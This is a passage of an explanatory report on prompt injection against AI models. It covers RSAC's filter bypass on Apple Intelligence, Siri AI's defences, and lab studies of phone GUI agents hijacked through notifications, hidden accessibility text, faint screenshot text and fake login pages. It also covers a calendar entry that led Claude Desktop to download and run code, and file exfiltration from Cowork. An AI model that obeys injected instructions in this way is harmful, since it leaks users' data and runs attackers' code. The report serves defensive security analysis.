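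The attack succeeded in 76 of 100 trials, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 83% for prompts assembled this way. That interval accounts only for random sampling error. RSAC does not give the size of the pools, and if they were small, many trials shared the same sentences and provided less information than 100 independent trials would have. The success rate may also differ in real apps, where the tasks and incoming text may be quite unlike the test's.

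### Forced words and stolen data

An attack in this test succeeded if the model produced the attacker's sentence and the filters let it through. The prompts contained no private data, and the researchers took nothing from real users.

The companion post goes further, suggesting that an attacker might have been able to reach health data in the fitness app SmartGym or family videos in the editing app VLLO, though the published test attacked neither app. The more careful technical post says the damage depends on what data and functions an app's developer has connected to the model, and on any defences the developer has added.

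Neither post describes an attack that changed anything in an app. If an app let the model add contacts, an attacker might try to save their own number under a trusted name, but neither post reports testing this.

The 76% figure may understate the danger in one respect. The researchers had to defeat the filters because they wanted the model to produce forbidden words. An attacker who only wanted to add a false contact might not need forbidden words, and so could perhaps skip the disguise. The researchers did not report how often the injection worked by itself.

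They reported the attack to Apple on 15 October 2025, and Apple shipped protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026. The fix reached only people who installed the update, whereas Google and Microsoft fixed the Gemini and Copilot flaws on their own servers. Petros Efstathopoulos, RSAC's vice president of research and development, told The Register (2026) that the fix stops the attack RSAC developed, and called prompt injection in general "a cat and mouse problem".

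Apple reviewed the technical post before publication but did not answer The Register's questions, and its changes are not public. If it only updated the filters to detect this disguise, another disguise might work. SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* repeats the researchers' statement that they had seen no malicious use.

### What the new Siri can reach

Apple promised a more personal Siri in 2024, then postponed it in March 2025, saying the work was taking longer than it had thought. Apple did not cite security, but Willison, in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*, had "a hunch" that it was the reason for the delay, since the planned assistant would read strangers' messages and also act for the user.

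Apple (2026) announced the result, Siri AI, on 8 June. It can search the user's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about what is on the screen, and look things up on the web. It can also search other companies' apps if their developers have connected them to Spotlight, the device's search index. Its actions include drafting emails, editing and sharing photos, and adding a recipe to the Notes app.

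Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes a demonstration in which Siri planned a party for a football match. It fetched the fixtures from the web, found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's old messages, wrote an invitation and prepared to send it to a group chat. This single task combined untrusted text from the web, private messages and a way to send text out, which are the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

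Siri AI arrived with iOS 27 on September 14 (Engadget, *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14*, 2026). It is hard to avoid on a phone where it is switched on. Apple has merged Siri with Spotlight, so people who swipe down to look for an app now invoke Siri as well, according to Klosowski's *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access in iOS 27* (2026), a guide for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

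Apple has kept adding to Siri. iOS 27.2 lets it recall earlier conversations, according to MacRumors' *Everything New in iOS 27 Beta 3* (2026). This helps a user find the name of a restaurant again, but an injected instruction in an old conversation could also carry over into a new one.

Apple is still testing a larger change. On 3 November it let any developer try connecting an app's own actions to Siri, according to the announcement quoted in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026). Apple's examples are checking a delivery, booking a table and placing an order. Developers can also write "skills" that teach Siri to combine several actions. *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the App Store will start accepting such apps in spring. Until then, most of these new sinks exist only on developers' test devices.

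### Private from Apple, open to strangers

Apple calls Siri the world's most private digital assistant, and it has a serious case for saying so. The search index and the list of available app actions stay on the device. When a request needs a larger model, the device sends it to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple says do not keep personal data or make it available to anyone, including Apple. Outside researchers can download and inspect the software. Some of these servers are now in Google's data centres, but Crosley reports in *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection* that Apple still controls the software on them.

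These protections limit what Apple and its suppliers can learn about a user, but they don't stop hostile text from steering the model. In one of Apple's examples, a user receives a message about a potluck supper and asks Siri what to bring. Siri has to read the message to answer. If the sender has added an instruction to look up the user's hotel booking and text it back, that instruction also enters the model's context, whether the model runs on the phone or in the cloud. If Siri followed it, the sender would get the booking even though Apple learned nothing about it.

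RSAC's attack steered a model running on the device, which is direct evidence that keeping a model there does not protect it from injection. As Scientific American notes, encryption protects data in storage and in transit but cannot stop an assistant from misusing access it already has.

Apple's engineers treated the two problems separately when developers questioned them in Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026). They answered a question about hijacked models with one set of measures and questions about cloud privacy with another. Someone trying to get at a user's data through Siri meets different obstacles depending on where they start:

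| Who wants the data | What stands in the way |
|---|---|
| Apple, or someone with access to its servers | Processing on the device, and cloud servers that keep nothing after a request |
| Another app on the phone | The sandbox, and a protected process that alone gathers data for Siri |
| Someone holding the locked phone | A demand to unlock it before sensitive actions |
| A stranger whose message Siri reads | Requests for confirmation, and labels on untrusted text |

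Strong privacy may even make attacks harder to detect. Gemini runs on Google's servers, which is partly why Google could say that nobody had exploited the Gemini calendar flaws. A company that blocks its own access to users' requests is presumably less likely to find an injection among them.

Apple has cited the risk of prompt injection in a dispute with regulators. Siri AI is not available on iPhones or iPads in the European Union, and Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Apple says the law would force it to give rival assistants nearly unlimited access to the device, and points out that researchers have hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. It proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, that would give rivals controlled access to Siri's abilities, phased in over 18 months. Apple says the European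 Commission refused.

Prompt injection is a real danger for both Siri and its rivals. Better protection against hostile text would set Siri apart, but its privacy record is not evidence that it has such protection.

### What Apple does about injection

Apple devoted a session at its June conference to prompt injection (*Secure your app*, 2026). Its engineers told developers that solving indirect prompt injection is "an active research area" and that the best approach for now is to understand the risk and reduce it. They had designed Siri AI using some of the measures they recommended.

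They distinguish two ways an injection can corrupt an action. In data poisoning, the assistant takes the action the user wanted but uses the attacker's details, such as sending a message meant for the user's mother to the attacker. In action poisoning, the attacker changes the action itself. For example, when a user asks for a summary of an email, the assistant instead opens a web address with the email's text attached.

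A user who asked only for a summary would be surprised by a request to confirm opening a web page, but a user who asked to send a message would expect a confirmation request and would have to notice that the recipient was wrong.

Apple advises developers to start with deterministic measures, which work the same way whatever the model outputs. Developers can remove sensitive details from text before it reaches the model, so the model cannot leak them. They can also require confirmations and an unlocked device. Apple then adds probabilistic measures, mainly spotlighting, which tags outside text as untrusted. The engineers acknowledge that an attacker could write an injection that cancels the tags, which is consistent with Ye and colleagues' findings about role labels.

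A risk check outside the language model determines when Siri asks for confirmation. When an app offers Siri an action of a standard type, such as deleting a photo, the action inherits Apple's data about that type's side effects. Before running an action that Siri's model has chosen, the system uses this data and the current state of the device to assess the risk. If the risk is high, the system asks the user to confirm, and it doesn't run the action if the user declines.

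The current state matters because harmless actions can become useful to an attacker. Apple gives the example of a kitchen timer. Setting one does no damage, but an injected instruction could make the model write more instructions in the timer's label. When the user later asks which timers are running, the label enters the context of a new conversation. A fixed list of dangerous actions would probably leave timers out.

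This partly solves a problem with Android's permissions, which is that the system receives each call without the reason for it. Apple's check can apparently take into account whether outside content might have influenced the request. Rehberger recommended something similar after getting past Google's rule. Apple's engineers did not say how long their system keeps treating requests as possibly influenced after Siri reads a stranger's text. If it stopped after one turn, as Google's did, delayed tool invocation might work on Siri too.

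In June the engineers explained that the risk data came with Apple's standard action types, but the new custom actions that apps define may not match any of those types. Apple will need another way to judge the risk of an action such as "place an order", which could mean buying a pizza or a thousand shares.

### The first months after release

In June, Scientific American noted that no independent researchers had tested the new Siri in real-world use. As of early December, no one appears to have published a working injection against it. RSAC's 76% figure can't be applied to the new Siri, because the researchers tested an earlier, smaller model without Siri's tools or confirmations.

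The known security fault is of a different kind. Apple warns in its notes for the iOS 27.3 test version that Siri may sometimes show an app's data without asking the user to unlock the device, even when the developer requires unlocking. Antipov (2026) reports the warning in *Apple открыла Siri AI всем разработчикам. Но простым пользователям придётся подождать* and says there are no confirmed attacks. Like the Gemini fault that let strangers send texts from a locked phone, this one lets someone holding the phone bypass a check. It shows that even a deterministic measure protects users only if it is implemented correctly.

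The lack of a published injection attack is weak evidence that Siri resists such attacks. Siri AI had been out for less than three months, and researchers usually give a company time to fix a flaw before they describe it. RSAC waited almost six months after reporting its attack to publish it, and SafeBreach waited more than nine after reporting the notification attack on Gemini. On either schedule, an attack reported to Apple in Siri's first week would still be unpublished.

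## Phone agents that read the screen and operate apps

Siri controls apps through functions that their developers provide. Many apps provide none, so another kind of assistant uses a phone the way its owner does, by reading the screen and tapping it. Researchers call these assistants mobile GUI (graphical user interface) agents. Google and ByteDance have released products that work this way, but most of the evidence on how attackers can hijack such agents comes from laboratory tests of open-source software.

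### From a screenshot to a tap

Suppose a user asks an agent for the time of a train from Tokyo to Osaka. The agent captures the screen and, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, numbers the buttons and text fields in the image. It sends the image to a model with the user's request and a record of its earlier actions. The model returns a single action, such as tapping item 3 or typing "Osaka". The software carries out the action, and the agent captures the changed screen. The loop ends when the model indicates that the task is finished, an error stops it, or it reaches a step limit.

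A phone agent runs the same loop of tool calls as in the window example, but with much more general tools. An assistant with a calendar tool and a window tool is limited to what those tools allow, while an agent that can tap and type can press "send", "buy" or "delete" in any app it can open.

A phone agent also reads far more while doing a task. *MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Android test tasks that take 27.8 steps on average. An agent doing one of these looks at roughly 28 screens, and strangers may have written part of what is on any of them.

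### Text that only the agent sees

Some agents work from screenshots, while others read the accessibility tree that Android provides for screen readers. Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Not an A11y* that using the tree is cheaper and more reliable than using screenshots alone.

Many agents use both screenshots and the accessibility tree. *PriMobiBench* (2026) lists results on AndroidWorld, a test of everyday phone tasks. Two agents that used both completed 84.5% and 76.7% of the tasks, and two that used only screenshots completed 75.0% and 73.3%. The agents ran on different models, so the tree may not explain the difference.

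Both the accessibility tree and the screenshot can contain text that the user cannot see. An accessibility tree may include words that are not on the screen, such as a description of a photograph for a blind user, and an app can put an instruction there too. A screenshot includes the areas cut off by the display's rounded corners and camera gap. It can also contain text too faint for a person to notice but clear enough for a model to read. A user who watched every step could therefore miss the instruction that hijacked the agent.

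The accessibility tree also doesn't reliably show who wrote the text. In *From Observations to Authorized Actions*, Ahn and Lee (2026) used an app to display a web page that contained an embedded page from a different web address. The browser had both addresses, but the accessibility data they inspected identified only the app, so an agent reading that data could not tell an article from an advertisement embedded in it.

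### Nine places to leave an instruction

Deivasigamani and colleagues tested MobileRun and Mobile-Use, two frameworks that run a model in a loop, on Samsung phones. They used two open-weight models, Gemma4:31B and Qwen3.6:35B, which anyone can download. In each trial, they gave the agent an ordinary task, such as summarising the day's calendar, and placed an instruction where the agent would come across it.

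For eight of the nine injection points, the instruction was to open the phone's settings, find the build number (which identifies the software version), and include it in the answer. A build number is harmless, and the answer went to the user, not to an attacker, so these trials tested whether outside text could make an agent leave its task and open another app, but not whether an attacker could extract data.

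The researchers ran MobileRun in four configurations, with or without a separate planning stage and with or without screenshots. Eight injection points applied to all four configurations, and a ninth applied only to the two with planning, making 34 combinations. They ran each combination five times with each of two models, for a total of 340 trials. Mobile-Use had one configuration and eight injection points, for a total of 80 trials.

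| Where the instruction was | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| An overlay in the browser during a browser task | 75% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| A browser overlay during a task in another app | 50% | 5% | 60% | 0% |
| An app's accessibility tree, but not its visible screen | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
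| A web page's terms and conditions | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| A calendar event's description | 70% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| A grocery list in a notes app | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| The notes field of a contact called "Mom" | 85% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| The framework's own guide to using an app | 100% | 100% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Published overall rate | 82.2% | 54.4% | 75.0% | 15.0% |

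In MobileRun, instructions inside the material the user had asked about generally worked more often than notifications and overlays. Wording may be part of the reason. The notification and both overlays used the same general-purpose demand, while the researchers tailored most of the other instructions to the task. The grocery list, for example, included the build number as its last item. But wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the text hidden in the accessibility tree also used the general-purpose demand and worked 95% of the time with Gemma.

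The zeros in the last column are weak evidence that those attacks don't work, because each is based on only five trials. An attack that works a third of the time would fail all five about one time in eight. Deivasigamani and colleagues present the rates as descriptive results for these configurations, not precise estimates. They also warn that a settings page left open after one trial may have made the next attack easier.

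The guide was the most effective place for an instruction, and probably the hardest for a stranger to reach. It consists of notes on how to operate particular apps, which MobileRun gives to the model as planning advice. When the researchers added an unauthorised step to the Gmail notes, the attack succeeded in all 20 trials. A stranger could not do this just by sending an email, but would need some way to change the notes or persuade the user to install notes the stranger had written.

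### What the overall rates average

The published attack success rates for MobileRun don't match the number of trials. The paper defines the rate as successful trials divided by all trials, and each model had 170 trials. But the published rates of 0.822 and 0.544 correspond to 148 and 98 successes out of 180.

They are in fact plain averages of the nine rates in the table, so the guide, with ten trials per model, counts as much as each of the other injection points, which had twenty. Counting every trial equally instead gives 138 out of 170 (81.2%) for Gemma and 88 out of 170 (51.8%) for Qwen.

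That correction is small, but the choice of average matters more when comparing the two frameworks. Mobile-Use had no guide to attack and always used planning and screenshots, so the closest comparison is with MobileRun's planning and screenshot configuration on the eight injection points they share. With Qwen, attacks succeeded in 18 of 40 trials against MobileRun and 6 of 40 against Mobile-Use. With Gemma, they succeeded in 23 of 40 against MobileRun and 30 of 40 against Mobile-Use. The researchers conclude that Mobile-Use appears more robust in aggregate, but in this comparison it was more robust only with Qwen.

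### Adopting an instruction, acting on it and completing it

An agent can go wrong without completing the attacker's goal, so Deivasigamani and colleagues recorded three outcomes. "Context drift" meant the model adopted the attacker's instruction as part of its reasoning or plan; merely quoting it to the user did not count. An "unauthorized action" was at least one step towards the attacker's goal, such as opening the settings. The third outcome, a successful attack, also required the agent to find the build number and disclose it in its responses or logs.

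| | Adopted | Acted on | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRun, Gemma | 92.2% | 88.9% | 82.2% |
| MobileRun, Qwen | 57.8% | 56.1% | 54.4% |
| Mobile-Use, Gemma | 85.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Mobile-Use, Qwen | 32.5% | 27.5% | 15.0% |

The difference between starting an attack and completing it matters most for Mobile-Use with Qwen, the combination that looks safest. It started the attack in 11 of 40 trials and completed it in 6. An agent that opens the settings and then gives up has done no harm. But if the attacker's goal had needed only one tap, such as accepting a contract already on the screen, some of the unfinished attempts might have succeeded.

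The adoption figures are the least certain because the researchers inferred adoption mainly from the agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Actions are easier to verify because the logs record each one.

Screenshots made almost no difference when the instruction was only in the accessibility tree. The model could have noticed that the text was missing from the picture, but having both views is of little use if nothing makes it compare them. The hidden text misled MobileRun with Gemma in 10 of 10 trials with screenshots and 9 of 10 without. With Qwen, it did so in 6 trials with screenshots and 7 without.

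Across all injection points, adding screenshots reduced the success rate in three of four comparisons. The largest drop was from 89% to 62%, for Gemma with planning. For Gemma without planning, the rate rose from 85% to 90%.

### When a hostile app is already on the phone

Zhang and colleagues devised seven attacks on agents that control a phone from a PC and tried them on five open-source agents, AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. Every agent was vulnerable to at least six of the attacks. Two intercept text that the agent types, and the other five change what the agent sees or what its PC does.

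Two attacks display text that a screenshot captures but a person doesn't see. One makes the text very faint, and the other puts it behind the display's rounded corners. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each read the faint text in at least 18 of 20 trials at every level of faintness tested.

However, the faint text was a meaningless test phrase, and the attack counted as successful if the model could read it. Zhang and colleagues deliberately did not address how to write an instruction that a model would follow. Their result shows that an attacker can get unseen text to a model. Deivasigamani and colleagues show how two models responded to hostile text they received.

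In another attack, when the agent opened WeChat, a Chinese messaging and payments app, the hostile app covered it with a fake login page. Every agent entered the user's password in all 20 trials. A fake login page can fool people too, but a person might wonder why they had to log in again.

The two remaining attacks exploit the connection to the PC. Four of the agents save each screenshot on the phone before copying it to the PC, and a hostile app can alter the file before then. Four also insert text from the model into a command on the PC without making it safe first, so specially written text on the phone's screen can make the PC run a program. The researchers used this method to open the Windows calculator.

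They then combined three attacks against AppAgent. They used faint text to make the agent wait, which gave the hostile app time to alter the next screenshot. The altered screenshot made the PC run a command. The command only created a file, but an attacker could use the same method to install malware on the PC.

These last two faults are ordinary programming errors, and some of the agents already avoid them. MobA sends its screenshots to the PC without saving them on the phone, and Open-AutoGLM encodes text so that the PC cannot interpret it as a command. The corner attack is harder to prevent because it comes from the shape of the display. Agents could blank out the corners of each image, but Zhang and colleagues consider this only a workaround.

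All seven attacks require the victim to have installed a malicious app. According to the paper's list of requirements, only intercepting broadcast text needs no permission, and that attack steals data without hijacking the agent. Drawing faint text over other apps, altering files and detecting that WeChat has opened all need access that the user must grant. The list is therefore less alarming than the paper's summary, which suggests that a malicious app can hijack an agent without any special permission.

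Most of the attacks in *Not an A11y* need only hostile content, which anyone can deliver by publishing a web page, sending a calendar invitation or triggering a notification, as SafeBreach did to Gemini. The exceptions are the text hidden in the accessibility tree, which came from an app the researchers controlled, and the altered guide, which required access to the framework's own files. For the grocery list and contact attacks, a stranger would first have to get the user to accept a shared note or a contact card.

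Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide instructions in a picture sent through a chat app, so the attack would not need a malicious app. They do not demonstrate this, and the compression that messaging apps apply to pictures might destroy the hidden text.

### Stronger models and better-fitted attacks

Neither study tested a commercial phone assistant, and Gemma and Qwen are much smaller than the models behind the leading products. Other researchers have tested stronger models, and their results at first seem contradictory.

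In *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered reviews, comments and messages in screenshots from ten popular apps. They gave each of five models a single screenshot and an innocent request, then counted how often the model chose the attacker's action. The rates ranged from 23.0% to 30.2% across the models. By app, the average rate was highest for Amazon, at 43%, and lowest for TikTok, at 20%. An attack's success did not depend on how realistic the altered text looked to people. The models included GPT-4o-mini and several open-weight ones, so the study is more informative about how ordinary posts can carry an attack than about the best available models.

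*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 142 complete tasks in 13 real Android apps, with a hostile instruction tailored to each task. Gemini 3 Pro followed the instruction at least partly in 66.9% of the runs that counted, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 47.5%. MAI-UI-8B, a small model specialised in operating screens, had the lowest rate, at 40.4%.

The small model, MAI-UI-8B, was not necessarily safer. The researchers excluded runs in which the agent never reached the hostile text, which happened in 53 of the 142 tasks for MAI-UI-8B and 12 for Gemini. If those runs count as harmless, the rates become 25% for MAI-UI-8B and 61% for Gemini. A user of the small model would suffer fewer attacks partly because it often fails to do what they ask.

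Jin and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about Gemini. When they reused attack texts from earlier tests, changing only details such as names, 6.8% succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 34.5% against GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a model small enough to run on a phone. They then used an automated system to adapt the attacks. It tracked each agent through the task, picked a screen where the agent was about to make an important decision, and rewrote the text for up to 15 rounds. The success rate rose to 85.1% for both models.

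Gemini's 66.9% and 6.8% probably differ mostly because of how well the injected text fit the task. Chen and colleagues wrote each instruction for the task in which it appeared, whereas the recycled texts often didn't suit the app they were in. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the versions of Gemini and the scoring rules also differed. Still, they suggest that a stronger model ignores clumsy attacks but follows injected instructions that look like part of its task.

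A real attacker would not have all of that system's advantages. The system could watch the agent work and try again on the same task, whereas a stranger who posts a restaurant review doesn't know who will read it or what they will have asked the agent to do. But the stranger could buy the same phone and practise on common requests, such as reordering a meal. Nearly half of the 83 test cases also used a fake dialog box in an app the attacker had tampered with. In the 44 that relied on text alone, Gemini's rate was still 81.8%.

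In *Mobile GUI Agents under Real-world Threats*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested open-source and commercial agents on 122 live tasks and more than 3,000 fixed scenes. Content from third parties misled every agent, at average rates of 42.0% in the live tasks and 36.1% in the fixed scenes.

*When AI starts to take actions*, a talk summary from the security conference CanSecWest, describes an attack on a smartphone whose built-in model can tap and swipe in any app. The researchers made the model take actions they chose despite its safeguards, and gained access to messages, media and the assistant's memory. This is the most direct evidence that the problem extends to finished products, though the summary gives no success rate.

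### What Google documents about Gemini

Gemini's screen automation is much narrower in scope than the agents in these studies, since it works only in selected ride, food and grocery apps. Google's help page for the feature, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, adds that users must be at least 18 and signed in with a personal account. If an app offers Gemini a direct connection, Gemini uses that instead of operating the app through the screen.

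The page lists several safeguards. Gemini may stop and ask the user to take over when an app needs a password or payment details, or to complete a transaction. It "aims to" ask for confirmation before sending a message to a driver or changing a delivery address. Google also designed it to stay within the apps and actions relevant to the task.

That last restriction would probably stop the build number attack. Even if a restaurant's description led the model to look for the number, it should not be able to open the settings app. Attacks that stay inside the ordering app are harder to rule out. Google says, for example, that an injected instruction might place an order without confirmation, change the delivery address or send messages through an app's chat. All three use functions that Gemini may need for a legitimate order.

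Google warns that the safeguards "don't guarantee protection against all risks" and calls monitoring the most important protection. It also makes users responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases. But constant monitoring conflicts with the purpose of the feature. *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), Google's launch announcement, promises that Gemini will work in the background. Someone who has to watch Gemini order a pizza gains little over ordering it themselves. Watching could reveal a wrong address in time to stop the order, but it would not reveal text that only the agent can see.

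The help page does not explain whether Gemini reads screenshots, the accessibility tree or both, or how the software enforces the limits on apps and actions. Privacy Guides complained in May 2026 that Google's plans did not make clear how users could protect themselves against prompt injection. Jin and colleagues tested the model without Google's confirmations and app restrictions, so their 85.1% figure is not an estimate for this product. It does suggest that those protections matter, because a determined attacker can probably get past the model.

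### The Doubao phone and the apps that shut it out

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, started with far fewer limits. In early December 2025 it launched an assistant based on its Doubao model on the Nubia M153, a phone made by ZTE. Scientific American reported that the phone was available only in limited quantities and that ByteDance planned to license the assistant to other Chinese manufacturers.

Doubao is part of the phone's system software and needs no PC. According to *Turing Test on Screen* (2026), it reads the screen with a vision model and holds a permission that lets it send taps directly to other apps. A user could ask it to open WeChat and tell their wife they would be home in 20 minutes. WeChat did not have to agree to this or provide a function for it.

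Other companies soon objected. Li, Lv and Zheng (2025), in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*, reported that WeChat was logging users out with a warning about an abnormal login environment, and that the Agricultural Bank of China's app was among those blocking the assistant. Caixin Global (2025) reported that the shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay were also blocking it, and that WeChat's owner, Tencent, denied taking targeted action.

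ByteDance backed down within days, announcing on 6 December that Doubao would no longer operate banking and payment apps or collect rewards meant for human users, according to Tech Edition (2025). Gizmochina reports that the company also stopped Doubao from playing competitive games and temporarily disabled its control of WeChat. ByteDance said it did not store screen data on its servers or train its models on users' activity. Like Apple's privacy promises, these practices would not stop a stranger's text from steering the assistant.

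The reports attribute the dispute to automated logins, unfair rewards and control over the apps' users, and do not mention prompt injection. The restrictions would still have reduced the damage from an injection, because a hijacked assistant cannot transfer money through a banking app it cannot open. They also prevented Doubao from paying a bill at its owner's request.

App companies may find such bans hard to enforce without ByteDance's cooperation. An app can try to detect automation by checking whether the phone moves slightly with each tap. *ActReal* (2026) describes a prototype agent with system-level access that sends taps to an app and replaces the phone's motion sensor readings, so the agent's taps could pass for a person's in an app that relies on those readings.

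## Desktop assistants that can open files and run commands

A phone assistant works through apps, either by calling their functions or by tapping their buttons. A desktop assistant with a tool for running commands may not need apps. It can do what a user can do by typing at a command line, such as copy a folder or download and start a program, and its commands run with the user's permissions.

How much a hostile message can reach depends on which account the assistant's commands run under, which files that account can open, and whether anyone has to approve the commands. Claude's desktop extensions, the self-hosted assistant OpenClaw and the agent features in Windows differ on all three.

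### From a calendar entry to a running program

Claude Desktop is Anthropic's app for personal computers. Users can add extensions, which connect Claude to other programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to a model. Installing one takes a click, as with a browser add-on. Unlike a browser add-on, which runs in a sandbox, a desktop extension runs as an ordinary program with the user's permissions.

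*Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, published in February 2026 by the browser security company LayerX, describes how a calendar entry could exploit a desktop assistant. The test computer had a connection to Google Calendar and an extension called Desktop Commander, which runs commands. The researchers created a calendar entry with a bland title and plain-language instructions to download code from a public website and run the file that builds it, which can contain any command its author likes. They then asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it".

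Claude read the calendar, found the two steps and used Desktop Commander to carry them out. The downloaded code ran with the user's permissions. The loop of tool calls was the same as in the window example, except that Claude controlled a command line instead of a window.

The attack was simpler than the calendar attack on Gemini, which needed fake markers and a delayed trigger to get around Google's rules. LayerX found no fixed rule that stopped calendar text from reaching a tool that runs commands.

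The attack relied heavily on the user's wording, though. By saying "take care of it," the user asked Claude to act on what it found, and a programmer's own calendar might well contain a reminder to download and rebuild a project. Claude treated a stranger's entry as if it were such a reminder. LayerX doesn't report trying a request that only asked what was on the calendar. It calls the attack reliable but doesn't say how many times it tried it.

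LayerX reports that more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions are affected, but it does not say how many of those users had both a calendar connection and a command tool, which the attack requires. The attacker would also have to get the entry onto the calendar, which Google's known-sender setting can prevent.

### Anthropic's refusal and the argument over blame

Anthropic chose not to change anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that the company told LayerX the attack "falls outside our current threat model", meaning the set of attacks it undertakes to resist. A spokesperson said the victim must have installed the tools on purpose and "granted permission to run them without prompts". Anthropic added in a statement to Security Boulevard, reported in *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in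 Google Calendar*, that users' configuration choices and their system's existing controls define the security boundary.

LayerX complained that Claude didn't ask for confirmation, and Anthropic answered that the user had switched confirmation off; both can be right. Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher, made a better point in CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026). He said he had tried Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, and that they asked for permission when a step went beyond the user's instruction. Permission to run a tool without prompts need not cover steps the user never asked for. The only evidence for this comparison is Paz's own account.

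The two sides also disagreed about severity. Paz gave the flaw 10 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual scale for software vulnerabilities. Geordie AI's *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability*, an analysis by a company that sells oversight of AI agents, rates it 7.6 to 8.0. It notes that Claude Desktop cannot run code when first installed. The user has to enable the calendar, install a command tool separately and then ask Claude to act. Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw that also scored 10, let attackers take over servers without any action by a user.

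A score of 10 is hard to defend here because version 3 of the scale lowers it to 9.6 if the user has to take part, even with every other setting at its worst. Whether the score should go as low as 8 depends on how much weight one gives to the unusual setup. A lower score on those grounds does not mean a lower risk for someone who already has that setup.

Anthropic had responded very differently to an earlier report. In July 2025 the security company Koi told it about flaws in three extensions that Anthropic had written for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes, which together had over 350,000 downloads. Koi's *PromptJacking* explains that the extensions pasted outside text, such as a web address, straight into a line of script, the same mistake that allows SQL injection. A crafted address could end the line early and add a command. A hostile web page could supply the address and get Claude to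 open it. Anthropic rated the flaws 8.9 for severity and released complete fixes on 28 August, eight weeks after the report.

The flaws Koi found and LayerX's attack would have done a victim much the same harm, because in both cases a stranger's text caused a program to run. Anthropic could correct the faulty code Koi found. But in LayerX's attack, the calendar connection and Desktop Commander both worked as intended, and Paz expected a fix to require a full redesign.

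Some of the experts CSO Online interviewed thought no vendor could fix the problem. Roy Ben Alta, who runs an AI company, said that chaining actions together is what agents are for, and that businesses should control which extensions their staff install. Rock Lambros, who runs a security company, blamed the lack of a "confirmation gate" between a harmless data source and a privileged tool. He pointed out that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code, its programming assistant, but shipped the extensions without one.

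Geordie AI finds serious objections to three possible fixes. Banning chains of tools would remove the product's main value, separating the tools' privileges would break legitimate work, and nobody has a robust defence against injection. But a vendor could allow chains and ask the user for approval when outside text leads to a command. Apple's risk check for Siri is an attempt at something like this, and Geordie AI recommends always requiring a human decision before code runs.

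### Claude's extensions in late 2026

Anthropic still describes desktop extensions as programs that run locally with the user's permissions. In its documentation, it now warns about prompt injection and tells users to click "Always allow" only for servers they trust. Users can also block individual tools.

In a larger change, much of Claude's work has moved off the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, sessions of Cowork, the part of Claude that carries out longer tasks, now run by default in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers. On individual subscriptions, only tasks started on the user's computer before 6 October 2026 still run locally. Commands that Claude runs in the cloud sandbox cannot damage the user's computer, and the sandbox disappears when the session ends.

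Extensions leave gaps in this protection. In the remaining local sessions, code that Claude writes runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one, but extensions run outside it. Anthropic also states that local MCP servers do not run in cloud sessions, but that if an administrator disables those servers, only file tools "remain available" to such sessions. This implies that a cloud session can otherwise call local tools through the desktop app, subject to the user's permissions. Malicious instructions in a calendar entry that Claude reads in the cloud might then still reach a tool that runs commands on the user's computer.

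Isolation also does little to protect files that the user has shared with the assistant. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack by the security company PromptArmor on an earlier version of Cowork. That version let Claude contact only approved sites, including Anthropic's own service for developers. The injected instructions included the attacker's account key for that service and made Claude upload the user's files to the attacker's account. As with Copilot's email leak, the data left through a domain the vendor trusted.

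### What OpenClaw may do by default

OpenClaw, previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computer or a rented server. It spread quickly in early 2026. Owners talk to it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. A program called the gateway receives each message, sends it to a language model and runs the tools the model calls.

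In Claude's case, someone had to install a command tool and waive the approval prompts. OpenClaw includes such a tool, and according to its documentation, the standard single-owner setup runs commands on the host computer without asking for approval. The project calls this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". An assistant that its owner texts from the supermarket is less useful if it has to wait for someone at home to click "approve".

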